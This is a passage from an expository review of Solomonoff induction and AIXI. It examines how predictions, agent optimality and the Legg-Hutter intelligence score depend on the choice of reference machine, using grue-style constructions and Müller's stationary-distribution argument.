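The bound limits only the expected total error, but Hutter and Muchnik show that totals far above it are rare. They use a slightly different measure of distance, whose expected total is at most ln(1/w), and prove that the chance of the total exceeding ln(1/w) by c is at most e^(−c/2). For c = 20 the chance is less than one in 20,000. A more serious limitation is that the bound doesn't show when the errors will occur. As Hutter acknowledges, after a fixed number of observations, bounds on the total guarantee nothing about the next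 prediction.

### Choosing the machine before or after the data

The claim that the choice of machine only matters up to a constant is true or misleading depending on what one fixes first. Sterkenburg separates the two cases.

In the first case, the two machines stay fixed while the data grows. The complexities of the data on the two machines differ by at most a constant, so the difference per symbol goes to zero. With 100-bit compilers in both directions, the complexities of a million-bit string differ by at most 0.0001 bits per symbol. Probabilities behave the same way if we take the t-th root of the probability of a string of length t, which is a kind of average probability per symbol. For the same million-bit string, these averages differ by less than one part in ten thousand.

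In the second case, the machine is chosen after the data are seen. Suppose a string of 1,000 coin flips has a complexity of about 1,000 bits on U. Anyone who has seen the string can use the design described above to build a machine on which its complexity is 1. The complexity per symbol is then about 1 on U and 0.001 on the new machine. If the string goes on to a million flips, the gap in complexity per symbol between these two machines falls below 0.001, as the theorem requires. But someone can then build another machine around the longer string and make the difference as large as they like.

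Real inference looks more like the second case. A scientist has one finite body of data and wants to predict what comes next. Scientists have not agreed on a reference machine in advance, so it helps little that predictions from two fixed machines would agree on average about data nobody has yet.

Two predictors can have the same average loss without agreeing. Suppose that on some sequence U always gives the symbol that comes next a probability of 1/2, while V alternates between 3/5 and 5/12. Both assign each pair of symbols a probability of 1/4, since 3/5 × 5/12 = 1/4. Their total losses are therefore equal after every second symbol, yet their predictions never converge. So a constant bound on the difference in total loss doesn't by itself force two predictors to agree on every sequence.

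### What "almost surely" covers

*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) nevertheless derives a strong theorem about agreement between universal priors from a 1962 result of David Blackwell and Lester Dubins. If two universal priors are corrected so that their probabilities sum to one, and both are updated on more and more of the same sequence, the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any one event almost surely goes to zero. This covers every event one could define on an infinite sequence, such as "the next bit is 0" or "there are infinitely many 1s".

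"Almost surely" allows exceptions, as long as the exceptional sequences together have probability zero. In this theorem, that probability comes from the priors, so someone who believes one of them must be certain of eventually agreeing with someone who uses the other.

No computable sequence can be an exception, because every universal prior gives each computable sequence a positive probability. If the source is a fair coin, however, each infinite sequence has probability zero, so the theorem's guarantee for the outcomes as a group does not extend to any particular one.

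With some choices of universal prior, M can fail to converge to the true probabilities on random sequences as well as on freak ones, such as a fair coin that lands heads forever. Hutter and Muchnik showed this using Per Martin-Löf's standard definition, under which a single sequence is random if it passes every statistical test that a program can carry out, including the test that heads and tails occur equally often in the long run. They constructed a universal prior and a sequence, random for a fair coin, on which the prior's predictions do not converge to 1/2.

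Hutter and Muchnik start from any universal prior and mix it half and half with a specially designed semimeasure. The mixture is also universal, because mixing only halves the constants in the dominance inequalities. On the constructed sequence, at least one of the two priors gives predictions that differ from 1/2 by more than some fixed amount at a lasting fraction of positions. Hutter and Muchnik left open whether every universal prior has such a sequence. They also built a predictor that converges on all random sequences, but it is not universal.

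Sterkenburg used their work to show that universal priors can fail to converge with one another on some sequences. Neth adds that Bayesian convergence theorems generally have such exceptions, so this is not a defect specific to Solomonoff's theory. That seems fair, since no program can print the exceptional sequences and no computable source has a positive chance of producing one. But the exceptional sequences refute the stronger claim, which Rathmanner and Hutter come close to making, that the predicted continuation becomes independent of the machine as the data get longer.

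### Grue emeralds and a gruesome machine

The more practical worry concerns data of ordinary length, and the philosopher Nelson Goodman raised it in the 1950s without mentioning computers. Call an emerald "grue" if it is green and someone has already observed it, or if it is blue and nobody has observed it yet. Every emerald observed so far has been both green and grue. The hypotheses that all emeralds are green and that all are grue therefore fit the evidence equally well, but they imply different colors for the next emerald.

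Whether "green" is a simpler idea than "grue" depends on the language. In English, "green" seems simpler because the definition of "grue" mentions the time of observation. But someone who grew up with "grue" and its opposite "bleen" (blue if already observed, otherwise green) would define "green" as grue if already observed, otherwise bleen.

Neth carries the example over to universal machines. A 0 stands for a green emerald and a 1 for a blue one. On an ordinary machine, the program for endless 0s is shorter than one that prints ten 0s and then only 1s. On a machine that Neth calls "gruesome", the second program is shorter. After ten 0s, a prior built on the ordinary machine favours another 0, while one built on the gruesome machine favours a 1. Neth sees nothing in Solomonoff's framework that makes one machine better than the other.

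We can use the earlier design to build a machine G that favors the grue hypothesis. If the first input bit is 0, G prints ten 0s and then 1s forever. If the first bit is 1, G processes the rest of the input as the ordinary machine U would. Suppose that under U, ten 0s have a probability of 1/64, and the next bit is then another 0 with a probability of 95%. Under G, ten 0s have a probability of 1/2 + 1/128 = 65/128. Almost all of that comes from the grue hypothesis, so under G the next bit is a 1 with a probability of more than 98%.

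If the eleventh symbol is a 0, it rules out the grue hypothesis, and from then on G makes exactly the same predictions as U. The losses in bits are as follows.

| Prior built on | First ten zeros | Eleventh zero | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| U, the ordinary machine | 6.00 | 0.07 | 6.07 |
| G, the gruesome machine | 0.98 | 6.10 | 7.07 |

The total losses differ by exactly one bit, the length of the compiler that lets G run U's programs. G predicted the first ten zeros much better than U did because it had them built in, but it then had a large loss on the eleventh. The totals are therefore nearly equal, even though the two machines made opposite predictions about the next emerald.

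### Will more data settle it?

The most common defence of Solomonoff's theory is that the choice of reference machine matters only for very small amounts of data. Its defenders add the compiler constant to the complexity of the source in the convergence bound and observe that the bound barely changes. Hutter takes roughly this view, but concedes that predictions can be arbitrary for sequences shorter than a typical compiler.

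This works well against G, whose predictions needed only one more zero to move close to U's. But it is a mistake to compare the length of the data with the length of the compiler, because the argument about G didn't depend on the switch coming after ten zeros. If the switch comes after a million zeros instead, G gives a 1 a probability of at least 98% at that point, and its total loss still exceeds U's by at most one bit.

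A longer compiler leaves room for many such mistakes. Consider a machine with these inputs:

- 0 prints ten 0s and then 1s forever.
- 10 prints a hundred 0s and then 1s forever.
- 110 prints a thousand 0s and then 1s forever, and so on through the powers of ten, up to a hundredth program that switches after 10¹⁰⁰ zeros.
- A hundred 1s in a row hand over the rest of the input to U.

The compiler for U's programs is the string of a hundred 1s, so it is 100 bits long. The program that switches after ten zeros has half of the total weight. Once an eleventh zero rules it out, the program that switches after a hundred zeros has at least half of the remaining weight, and the same happens at each later power of ten up to 10^100. If zeros keep coming, this prior gives at least even odds that the next bit is a 1 on a hundred occasions, the last of them after 10^100 zeros, which is more than anyone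 could ever observe.

The convergence reply therefore establishes something real but limited. Of the first 10¹⁰⁰ predictions on this sequence, the prior goes badly wrong on about a hundred. Anyone who cares about average performance can ignore that. Someone who has seen a thousand green emeralds and wants to know about the next one cannot, because the theorem doesn't say whether this is one of the hundred. Neth, following the philosopher Adam Elga, makes the same complaint in general terms: long-run agreement gives no reason to expect green rather than grue after any finite number of observations. (Neth's main argument is that computable approximations to the prior can lose even the long-run agreement.)

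### Will existing knowledge settle it?

A second reply is that nobody starts from nothing. Hutter (2007) and Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) suggest giving the predictor everything we already know. One way is to put the knowledge y before the new data x and predict how yx continues. Another is to give y to the reference machine as an extra input when measuring the complexity of each hypothesis, so that hypotheses that are easy to state in terms of y get more weight. A program can always ignore an extra input, so the complexity of the true source can hardly increase, and Hutter concludes that extra knowledge never misleads.

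If y is the whole of science, then yx is very long even when the new experiment has produced only three data points. Rathmanner and Hutter conclude that the choice of machine would then have little effect on the prediction.

A refinement of Solomonoff's bound supports the idea that relevant knowledge reduces errors. After n observations, it bounds the expected future errors by the complexity of the source given those observations, plus a small term for describing n. Rathmanner and Hutter give the example of a source that repeatedly shows the same picture, which takes a million bits to describe. The original bound allows on the order of a million errors. Once the predictor has seen the picture, "show it again" is a very short program, so the refined bound allows only a few more.

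The reply is convincing when existing knowledge bears on the question U and V disagree about. If a machine has a built-in bias towards copper being an insulator, a string y that contains the records of electrical experiments will correct it. The correction uses up part of the compiler constant, which leaves less of it for later mistakes.

But knowledge corrects a machine only if the machine's prior predicted that knowledge badly, and a gruesome machine's prior may have predicted it well. Let N be the length of y, say eight billion bits, or one gigabyte. Suppose V first reads seven bits, then treats the rest of the input as U would. Unless all seven bits are 1s, V also swaps 0s and 1s in everything it prints after the Nth symbol.

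Up to that point the swap makes no difference, so V gives every part of y exactly the same probability as U does, and y is no evidence for one machine over the other. If U then gives a 99% probability that the next symbol is 0, V gives that less than 2%, because 127 of the 128 possible openings lead to the swap. The compiler for U's programs is only seven bits long. V has to store only the number N, which takes 33 bits to write down, rather than a copy of y.

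V will recover quickly once new data arrive, with a total loss of no more than seven bits. But the point of adding prior knowledge was to make the very next prediction trustworthy. A further difficulty, which Neth mentions but sets aside, is that someone has to decide how to write scientific knowledge as a string of bits, and this is another choice of language.

Hutter claims only that prior knowledge makes predictions less sensitive to the choice among "reasonable" machines. V is surely not reasonable, and most people would reject it immediately. But they would have to reject it for its design, because U and V fit all existing knowledge equally well.

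## 2000 to 2007: AIXI and the first definitions of a universally optimal agent

The limits on how much a badly chosen reference machine can worsen performance apply to predictors, not to agents, whose actions partly determine what they will see. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, Hutter (2000) extended Solomonoff's theory to agents and called the result "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible". He acknowledged that it is difficult to prove in what sense the agent is optimal.

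### From predicting to acting

In each cycle, an agent chooses an action, and its environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. A policy specifies an action for every possible history. An environment gives the probability of each observation and reward, given the history and the agent's actions.

Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a guessing game in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). In each cycle someone tosses two coins, and the agent gets a reward of 1 if it guesses the number of heads. With fair coins, "one head" is right half the time and each of the other two guesses is right a quarter of the time. If each coin lands heads 80% of the time, "two heads" is right 64% of the time, and an agent that keeps track of the results should switch to it. The guesses don't affect the coins, so this is still a prediction problem with rewards attached.

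Their playground slide example also requires planning. In cycle k, resting at the bottom gives a reward of 2^(−k−4), climbing gives none, and sliding down gives 2^(−k). Climbing and then sliding gives more than five times the reward of resting for two cycles, but an agent that looks only at the next reward has no reason to climb.

To compare policies, we need a single number for a whole stream of rewards. The value of a policy π in an environment ν is

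V(π, ν) = E[ γ₁r₁ + γ₂r₂ + γ₃r₃ + … ] / (γ₁ + γ₂ + γ₃ + …).

Here rᵢ is the reward in cycle i, the discount γᵢ determines how much that cycle counts, and E is the average over everything that might happen when π acts in ν. Dividing by the sum of the discounts keeps the value between 0 and 1.

Which policy is better can depend on the discount. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly settles for a reward of 0.9 per cycle with one that explores for 80 cycles, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 per cycle. If each cycle counts 95% as much as the one before, the first agent has a value of about 0.90 and the explorer 0.21. At 99.9%, the explorer has the higher value, 0.94.

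Not discounting future rewards can also fail. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) gives an example in which working for √n days in a row without reward earns n days of holiday, each with a reward of 1. An agent that will live for 110 days should work for 10 days and then take 100 days off. An agent that lives forever can always earn a longer holiday by working one more day, so it never stops working and never gets a reward.

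### The AIXI formula

If the agent knows its environment μ, the best policy is simply the one that maximises V(π, μ). Hutter's idea was to replace the unknown μ with a universal mixture ξ of all environments that a program can express, each with a positive weight w(ν). A policy's value in the mixture is the weighted average of its values in the separate environments:

V(π, ξ) = Σ w(ν) · V(π, ν).

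AIXI is the policy with the highest value in ξ. Written out for a single decision, with equal discounts up to a final cycle m, its action in cycle k is

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(eₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) [ (rₖ + … + rₘ) · Σ(q) 2^(−length(q)) ].

The symbols have these meanings:

- aᵢ is the action in cycle i, and eᵢ is what the environment returns: an observation and the reward rᵢ.
- "arg max" selects the current action for which everything to its right is largest, and each later "max" assumes that the agent will also choose its best action in that cycle.
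- Each Σ(eᵢ) adds up the possible responses in cycle i, because the agent can't choose those.
- q runs over all programs that output e₁ to eₘ on the reference machine when they receive the actions a₁ to aₘ.

The dots stand for the same alternation of "max" and "Σ" in the cycles between k and m. The last sum excludes any program that would have given a different response at any point in the past, so learning needs no separate step. As in Solomonoff's prior, shorter programs get more weight.

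Nobody can compute this sum exactly, so Hutter also described AIXItl, which considers only programs of at most l bits and allows each t steps per cycle. It would need on the order of t · 2ˡ steps per cycle, or about 10³⁰¹ times t for programs of up to 1,000 bits.

### Two doors

Hutter gives a simple example showing that no policy can be optimal in every environment. An agent must go through one of two doors and can never come back. In one environment, the left door leads to a reward of 1 forever and the right door to 0 forever. In the other, the rewards are reversed.

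An agent that knows which environment it is in can achieve a value of 1. Any other agent must choose before it has evidence. If it goes left with probability p, its value is p in the first environment and 1 − p in the second, so the highest value it can guarantee across both is 1/2, at p = 1/2.

A predictor that must choose between endless zeros and endless ones also starts without evidence, but if its first guess is wrong, it gets only one symbol wrong. The agent that chose the wrong door learns of its mistake just as quickly but can do nothing to correct it.

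Even without irreversible choices, acting can be much harder than predicting. In another of Hutter's examples, only one of many actions is rewarded, just as only one combination opens a lock. A 20-bit combination has about a million candidates, and whatever order an agent tries them in, some lock will open only on the last attempt. For a deterministic sequence with a 20-bit program, Solomonoff's theory limits a predictor's total shortfall to about 14. When a predictor gives the correct symbol a probability below 1/2, seeing that symbol eliminates more than half of the remaining weight, whereas a failed combination eliminates only one candidate. Hutter concludes that no useful bound on an agent's errors can depend on the complexity of the environment alone.

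### Four weaker kinds of optimality

Hutter (2003) calls a model universal if it does not depend on the true environment and can solve any solvable problem. He describes this independence from the environment as "unbiased, model-free". An agent can be unbiased in this sense with any reference machine, as long as nobody chose the machine to suit the environment. Hutter's main claim is that AIXI should be universally optimal, and he considers several ways to make that precise.

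One benchmark is the policy that is optimal when the environment is known. AIXI meets this benchmark by definition if the environment is its own mixture, but it does not in general meet it in a particular environment. With equal weights on the two doors, the best value in the mixture is 1/2, while agents that know their environment would average 1. Hutter also suggests regarding AIXI as optimal by construction, as some statisticians regard Laplace's rule, because anyone who accepts the prior should accept the policy that does best under it. This defence is reasonable, but it depends entirely on the prior.

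A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy matches it in every environment and beats it in at least one. Hutter (2002), in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, proved that AIXI has this property:

1. Suppose some policy does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in one.
2. Every environment has a positive weight, so this policy has a higher weighted average than AIXI.
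3. AIXI has the highest weighted average by definition, so no such policy exists.

The two-door example suggests that Pareto optimality is a weak requirement. Every policy's two values add up to 1, so any gain in one environment is a loss in the other, and every policy is Pareto optimal. Hutter called Pareto optimality only a necessary condition, and Leike and Hutter (2015) later proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that every policy satisfies it in the class of all computable environments.

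Balanced Pareto optimality also weighs gains against losses. A policy has this property if no other policy has a higher weighted average over all environments:

Σ w(ν) · [ V(AIXI, ν) − V(π, ν) ] ≥ 0 for every policy π.

Suppose a rival does worse than AIXI in only one environment, by 0.001, and that environment has a 10-bit program. With weights of 2^(−K), the rival can gain at most 0.008 over AIXI in an environment with a 13-bit program, or 0.000125 in one with a 7-bit program. AIXI satisfies the inequality by definition, but only for its own weights. If the left-door environment has a weight of 2/3 and the other has 1/3, going left is the only balanced Pareto optimal choice. If we swap the weights, going right is the only such choice.

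The last candidate judges an agent by the true environment instead of by its own prior. A policy is self-optimising in a class of environments if its average reward in each one approaches that of an agent that knew the environment from the start. No policy achieves this for the two doors, so none can achieve it for all computable environments. But Hutter (2002) proved that if a class has a self-optimising policy, the policy with the highest value in a mixture over that class is also self-optimising.

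The proof works because the best policy for the mixture has the smallest weighted average shortfall. Its shortfall in the true environment μ is therefore at most any rival's weighted average shortfall divided by w(μ), the weight of μ in the mixture. If w(μ) is 1/1,000 and a rival comes within 0.0001 of the best value in every environment, the mixture's policy comes within 0.1 of the best value in μ. As the rival's shortfalls go to zero, this bound does too.

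Hutter applied the theorem to ergodic Markov decision processes. In a Markov decision process, what happens next depends only on the latest observation and action. "Ergodic" means that some policy visits every state infinitely often, so no state becomes permanently unreachable. With discounted rewards, the agent must also look further ahead as it gets older, which it does if the reward in cycle i is weighted by 1/i². An agent that always looks about 20 cycles ahead may never find long exploration worthwhile.

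This is the strongest of the early results, but it applies to a mixture over the restricted class. AIXI's mixture includes the two doors and every other environment with irreversible choices, so it does not meet the theorem's condition. Legg and Hutter nevertheless wrote in 2007 that AIXI provably converges to optimal performance in every environment where a general agent can, including ergodic Markov decision processes. That claim goes further than the theorem, whose limit Hutter (2003) had in effect acknowledged by pointing out that each restricted class has its own agent.

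### Legg-Hutter intelligence

Legg and Hutter turned AIXI's weighted average into a measure of intelligence for any agent. After reviewing definitions by psychologists and AI researchers, they took intelligence to be the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and expressed it as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ).

Their sum covers all computable environments whose total reward cannot exceed 1, so it needs no discount. The chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because chess is only one environment, with a small weight. A simple program that keeps statistics on which actions have led to reward should score higher. AIXI has the highest possible score if the test uses the same reference machine as the agent.

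The weights express Occam's razor, and Legg and Hutter defend them by noting that IQ tests already reward its use. An intelligent person asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10, although a more complicated formula fits the four numbers and gives 58. Legg and Hutter also imagine a game in which the player wins a $10 note with every "yes" and loses one with every "no", until the thirteenth "yes" gets the player shot. In their view, "yes" is still the intelligent answer in that round, even though someone not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might survive by luck.

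The example supports their distinction between intelligence and success, but "no" would be the intelligent answer on a machine where "shoot on the thirteenth yes" had a shorter program than "keep paying". *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) raises a broader objection. It endorses the link between intelligence and performance across many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights.

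Three environments are enough to show how the score depends on the machine. Two are the pair of doors. The third, based on one of Legg and Hutter's examples, gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent's action differs from its previous one. The first of two policies always goes left. The second goes right first and changes its action after every reward of 0, so in the third environment it earns a reward every second cycle. Each cycle's reward counts 95% as much as the previous cycle's.

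| Environment | Weight | Value of "always left" | Value of "right first, switch after 0" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left door pays | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| Right door pays | 1/4 | 0 | 1 |
| Changing action pays | 1/8 | 0 | 0.49 |
| Weighted sum | | 0.50 | 0.31 |

On this machine, "always left" is the more intelligent policy, even though it never responds to evidence. If we swap the weights of the two doors, its score drops to 0.25 and the other policy's rises to 0.56.

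Exchanging the weights also lowers the score of the toy version of AIXI. With the original weights, the best policy is to go left first and, if that gives no reward, to alternate from then on. This policy scores 0.62 with the original weights but only 0.37 with the exchanged weights, for which the best policy scores 0.62.

A form of the invariance theorem still holds. If one machine can run a second machine's programs with a c-bit compiler, each environment's weight on the first machine is at least 2^(−c) times its weight on the second, and the same bound applies to each policy's score. But all scores lie between 0 and 1. With a compiler of only 10 bits, a score of 0.9 on the second machine guarantees only about 0.0009 on the first. Unlike a predictor's total loss, an intelligence score doesn't grow with the data, so the constant remains important.

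### What AIXI learns, and what it never finds out

AIXI learns to predict the value of its own policy. As it acts, its estimate converges to the true value with probability 1, which Leike and Hutter call on-policy convergence. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike (2016) contrasts on-policy learning with off-policy learning, in which an agent follows one policy while it learns the value of another.

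The proof follows Solomonoff's. If we take the actions as given, the observations and rewards form a sequence, and dominance limits the total prediction error on it. But Hutter (2003) recognised that this limit is not enough for good decisions. To choose the best action, an agent needs accurate predictions for all the actions it could take, and the theorem covers only the ones it takes.

Suppose an agent has two levers and knows that lever A gives a reward of 0.6 every time. It has two hypotheses about lever B: either B gives a reward of 1 every time, or a single pull of B ends all rewards forever. If the agent's prior gives the harmful hypothesis a probability of 90%, pulling B has a value of 0.1, so the agent stays with A. If B is in fact the better lever, the agent still predicts every reward correctly, but after a million pulls of A it remains 90% sure that B is harmful. Both hypotheses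 predict the same rewards from A, so Bayes' rule never changes their probabilities.

Another machine might reverse the two probabilities. An agent that uses that machine gives B a value of 0.9, pulls B and earns 1 in every cycle. The two machines' weights differ by a factor of nine, or just over three bits. A predictor would lose at most about three extra bits in total from this difference, but the agent with the pessimistic prior loses 0.4 in every cycle.

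The invariance theorem doesn't carry over directly to agents. It compares two priors on the same data, but two agents with different priors can take different actions and so create different data. Each agent can then predict its own data perfectly even if the two never come to behave similarly.

Hutter (2003) hoped to avoid part of the problem by counting wrong decisions instead of lost reward. Taking the wrong door then counts as a single mistake, because nothing the agent does afterwards matters. An environment is asymptotically learnable if the proportion of wrong decisions goes to zero. Hutter claimed that AIXI could learn every relevant environment in this sense, though he allowed that "strange" exceptions might exist. Counting wrong decisions doesn't help with the pessimistic agent with the levers, which makes one in every cycle. Whether such cases are strange depends on both the prior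 and the environment.

### What Hutter and Legg said about the choice of machine

At first Hutter treated the reference machine as a minor detail. In his 2003 paper, he described the theory as having no adjustable parameters and said that AIXI "(slightly) depends" on the choice of machine. He called the horizon, or how far ahead the agent plans, the only significant arbitrariness in the model. But the discount he favoured there, 2^(−K(i)) for cycle i, also depends on the machine because it is defined by program lengths.

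Legg and Hutter were more cautious in 2007. They argued that basing their measure of intelligence on computation, rather than on skills that people value, avoids bias towards any culture or species. But they acknowledged that changing the reference machine can change which of two agents counts as more intelligent. They suggested limiting the machine's complexity, for example by restricting its number of states and symbols.

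Legg and Hutter also expected that switching between simple machines would make little difference to the scores of highly intelligent agents, and reported that the ranking of their simple example agents was not very sensitive to natural choices of machine. This expectation is plausible for environments where an agent can correct its mistakes, but harder to defend for the two doors example, which is simple to describe and in which the best policy for one set of weights can do badly under another. They mentioned a recent attempt by Markus Müller to identify the simplest universal machines, but concluded that "an elegant solution to this problem has not yet been found".

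## From 2006: attempts to single out a natural reference machine

Suppose a string s records the results of a million coin tosses. On an ordinary universal machine, almost certainly no program much shorter than s prints it, so s has an algorithmic probability of about 2^(−1,000,000). Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, which circulated from 2006 and appeared in a journal in 2010, describes a second universal machine that prints s when its input is 0 and, when its input starts with 1, runs the remaining bits as the ordinary machine would. The second machine gives s a probability of more than 1/2.

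Müller thought 2^(−1,000,000) was clearly the better answer, but nothing in the theory supports that preference, since both machines are universal. He looked for a mathematical difference between them and found one in how easily each can emulate the other. The machine with the built-in string s needs one extra bit to run the ordinary machine's programs, while the ordinary machine needs about a million extra bits to run the other's, because it has to be given a copy of s. Perhaps unnatural machines are hard to emulate in general, so that someone who assembled machines at random would rarely come across one.

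### A random walk among machines

If every universal machine U had a natural weight μ(U), one could average over the machines instead of choosing one:

P(s) = Σ μ(U) · P_U(s), over all universal machines U.

To find the weights, Müller lets the machines turn into one another. A machine that has read part of its input behaves from then on like a different machine, the one that starts where the first left off. The walk goes like this:

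1. Start from any universal machine U.
2. Consider the two machines that U turns into after reading a 0 and after reading a 1. At least one of them is universal.
3. If only one is universal, move to it. If both are, toss a coin.
4. Repeat from the new machine.

Müller hoped that in the long run the walk would spend a fixed share of its time at each machine, wherever it started. Those shares would form a stationary distribution, a set of weights that another step of the walk leaves unchanged.

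A simplified walk between two machines shows why this looked promising. One machine is ordinary, and the other has a random 20-bit string built in. At each step, the machine with the built-in string turns into the ordinary one with probability 1/2, and the ordinary one turns into it with probability 2⁻²⁰. In the long run, moves in each direction must be equally frequent, so the walk spends only one step in 524,289 at the machine with the built-in string. The averaged probability of that string is about 2⁻¹⁹, only twice what the ordinary machine alone gives it.

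### Why the walk never settles

No stationary distribution exists when all universal machines are included. Müller proves this with a machine M₁ that reads its input in blocks of one bit, two bits, three bits and so on. After the first block of all zeros, M₁ passes the rest of the input to an ordinary universal machine U. If the input ends before such a block appears, M₁ prints a 1 for each complete block.

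1. The first block is a single bit. If it is 0, M₁ turns into U. If it is 1, M₁ turns into a machine M₂, which still has all the longer blocks ahead of it.
2. M₂ reads two bits. The block 00 leads to U, and the other three blocks all lead to the same machine M₃, because M₁ only ever checks whether a block is all zeros.
3. In general, Mᵢ turns into U with probability 2⁻ⁱ and into Mᵢ₊₁ with probability 1 − 2⁻ⁱ.
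4. Every Mᵢ is universal, because a block of zeros always leads to U. They are also all different, because with no further input Mᵢ prints i − 1 ones.
5. The chance of never meeting a block of zeros is 1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × 15/16 × …, which is more than 0.2887.

A walk that starts at M₁ therefore has at least a 28.87% chance of never returning. Every universal machine can reach every other, so a standard theorem about random walks implies that the walk's long-run share of time is zero at every machine, not just at M₁. Müller compares M₁ to a computer virus, because it mostly emulates slightly altered copies of itself, and calls the result the "Markoff Chaney Virus" after a character in the *Illuminatus!* novels.

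A smaller set of machines can have a stationary distribution. Müller's example uses a reset code, such as 001, and a universal machine H that can run every other machine with programs that avoid the code. The set contains only machines that switch to H whenever the code appears in their input. From any of these machines, the next three bits are 001 with probability at least 1/8, so the walk keeps returning to H, which gets at least 1/8 of the stationary distribution's weight.

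But H is a free choice, and the machine with the million-bit string built in qualifies. It prints s on the input 0, so choosing it as H gives s a stationary probability of at least 1/8 × 1/2 = 1/16, which reproduces the problem the method was meant to solve. Müller's general bound on the weights doesn't prevent this either. In any set that contains both machines and has a stationary distribution, the bound allows the ordinary machine's weight to be anywhere from half to about 2^(1,000,000) times the other machine's weight.

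### Relabelling the outputs

Müller's second argument is simpler and more general. Müller relabels the output of every machine using a computable rule σ that permutes all finite strings, such as "flip every bit". If U turns into V after reading some bit, the relabelled U turns into the relabelled V after reading the same bit. The walk among the relabelled machines is therefore an exact copy of the original, with the same weights.

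If a set contains the relabelled version of each of its machines, a string and its relabelled version must therefore be equally probable. This is desirable for "flip every bit", since nobody has a reason to prefer 10111 to 01000. But the set of all universal machines contains the relabelled versions for every computable σ. Each string would need to have the same probability as infinitely many others, so every probability would have to be zero. This proves again that the full set has no stationary distribution.

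It also follows that no restricted set is uniquely natural. If a set has a stationary distribution, so does the set of its relabelled machines, and the random walk gives no reason to prefer one set over the other. For example, let σ swap s with a string of a million zeros and leave every other string unchanged. The relabelled set then gives s the probability that the original set gave to the million zeros, and vice versa.

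Müller gives relabelling a physical meaning. To measure the complexity of the state of a box of gas, a physicist must first write the state as a string, and could list the positions before or after the velocities. Any two formats differ by a computable permutation, so relabelling amounts to renaming the things the strings describe.

### Does every attempt have to fail?

Müller concludes that neither this approach nor any similar one can completely remove machine-dependence, because the ambiguity of renaming would remain. The argument is conclusive for criteria based only on how machines emulate one another, since if a machine meets such a criterion, so do all its renamed versions.

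When bits arrive one at a time, most permutations of strings make no sense because they scramble the order in which a sequence grows. *Realism about the external world*, a debate in print between the philosopher Kelvin McQueen and Müller, therefore allows only relabellings that respect growth. These may swap the names of the two possible next bits at any point in the sequence, as long as a program can carry out the swaps. This restriction, if anything, strengthens the argument. For any history x, one permitted relabelling swaps 0 and 1 immediately after x and changes nothing before that. A prior that is unchanged by this relabelling must give 0 and 1 equal probabilities after x. A prior that is unchanged by all permitted relabellings must do so after every history, so it treats the whole sequence as tosses of a fair coin, and past bits never affect its predictions.

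Goodman's grue is a special case, since swapping the two symbols after the tenth position turns "all emeralds are green" into "all emeralds are grue". A prior that is completely neutral between ways of naming the data therefore cannot learn, whatever machine one uses.

The argument is weaker against a criterion that uses something other than emulation, such as the number of parts in a machine or the format in which people usually record data. Müller answers that someone still has to choose the format, which is true but doesn't make all formats equally reasonable. The rule that exchanges s with a million zeros takes about a million bits to state in any familiar language, and few people would mind excluding it. The grue rule takes only a few words to state, so it is much harder to exclude on such grounds. The claim that machine-dependence can't be eliminated is therefore well supported, but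 how far it can be reduced depends on what else one is willing to assume.

### Small machines and short compilers

The obvious assumption is that a natural machine is a small one. Legg and Hutter had suggested limiting the number of states and symbols of a Turing machine, and others prefer a minimal programming language. A well-known candidate is John Tromp's binary lambda calculus, which encodes the lambda calculus, Alonzo Church's notation for functions, in bits. In this encoding, 00 begins a function, 01 applies one expression to another, and a run of 1s followed by a 0 stands for a variable. The program that returns its input unchanged is 0010.

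A language this small can't have a million-bit string built into it, which rules out the worst cases. But Tromp's code is one of several that a minimalist could defend. A code that uses one bit instead of two for applying a function would shorten some programs relative to others. Combinatory logic has no variables, and counting the states of Turing machines gives yet another ranking. To say which machine is smallest, we need a notation for describing machines, and choosing that notation means choosing a reference language again.

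In 1965, Kolmogorov doubted that anyone could choose a machine in a non-arbitrary way, but thought that reasonable candidates would differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands (quoted in Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen, 2025, *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?*). The complexity of *War and Peace* would then be well defined for practical purposes. If the novel compresses to five million bits, for instance, a disagreement of 500 bits is one part in ten thousand. But 500 bits are more than enough to reverse a prediction about the eleventh emerald.

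Bauwens and colleagues also ask whether a stricter definition of universality would narrow the choice of reference machine. Solomonoff required that a universal machine be able to run any other machine's programs after a fixed prefix. Kolmogorov required only that no other machine give complexities lower by more than a constant. For plain complexity, where programs don't need to mark their own end, the two definitions allow the same complexity functions. This is because, on a machine of Kolmogorov's kind, an input that begins with enough zeros is never the shortest program for anything, since there is a shorter way to describe the zeros. These inputs can therefore be used to run a universal machine of Solomonoff's kind without changing the complexity of any string.

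Another way to use size is to call a group of machines natural if each can run the others' programs with a compiler of at most, say, a few thousand bits. This excludes Müller's machine with the built-in string, since the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to emulate it, but it doesn't exclude gruesome machines. Many languages have a built-in command that runs programs written in the same language, so a compiler for the gruesome version of such a language needs only that command and an instruction to swap 0s and 1s after the tenth symbol. A Lisp interpreter written in Python is longer than that, so any limit large enough to put Python and Lisp in the same group also admits their gruesome versions.

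If we lower the limit until the gruesome versions drop out, the group shrinks to close variants of one language, and we still have to choose that language. Müller's relabelling argument adds a further difficulty, because relabelling a whole group doesn't change the lengths of the compilers within it. In 2011, Rathmanner and Hutter considered looking for a natural encoding of hypotheses instead of a natural machine, and similarly concluded that this may feel more intuitive but doesn't solve the core problem.

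### Physics as the reference machine

Özkural (2015), in *Ultimate Intelligence Part I*, avoids programming languages by treating the universe itself as the reference machine. The complexity of a message x is the volume of the smallest physical device that can emit it:

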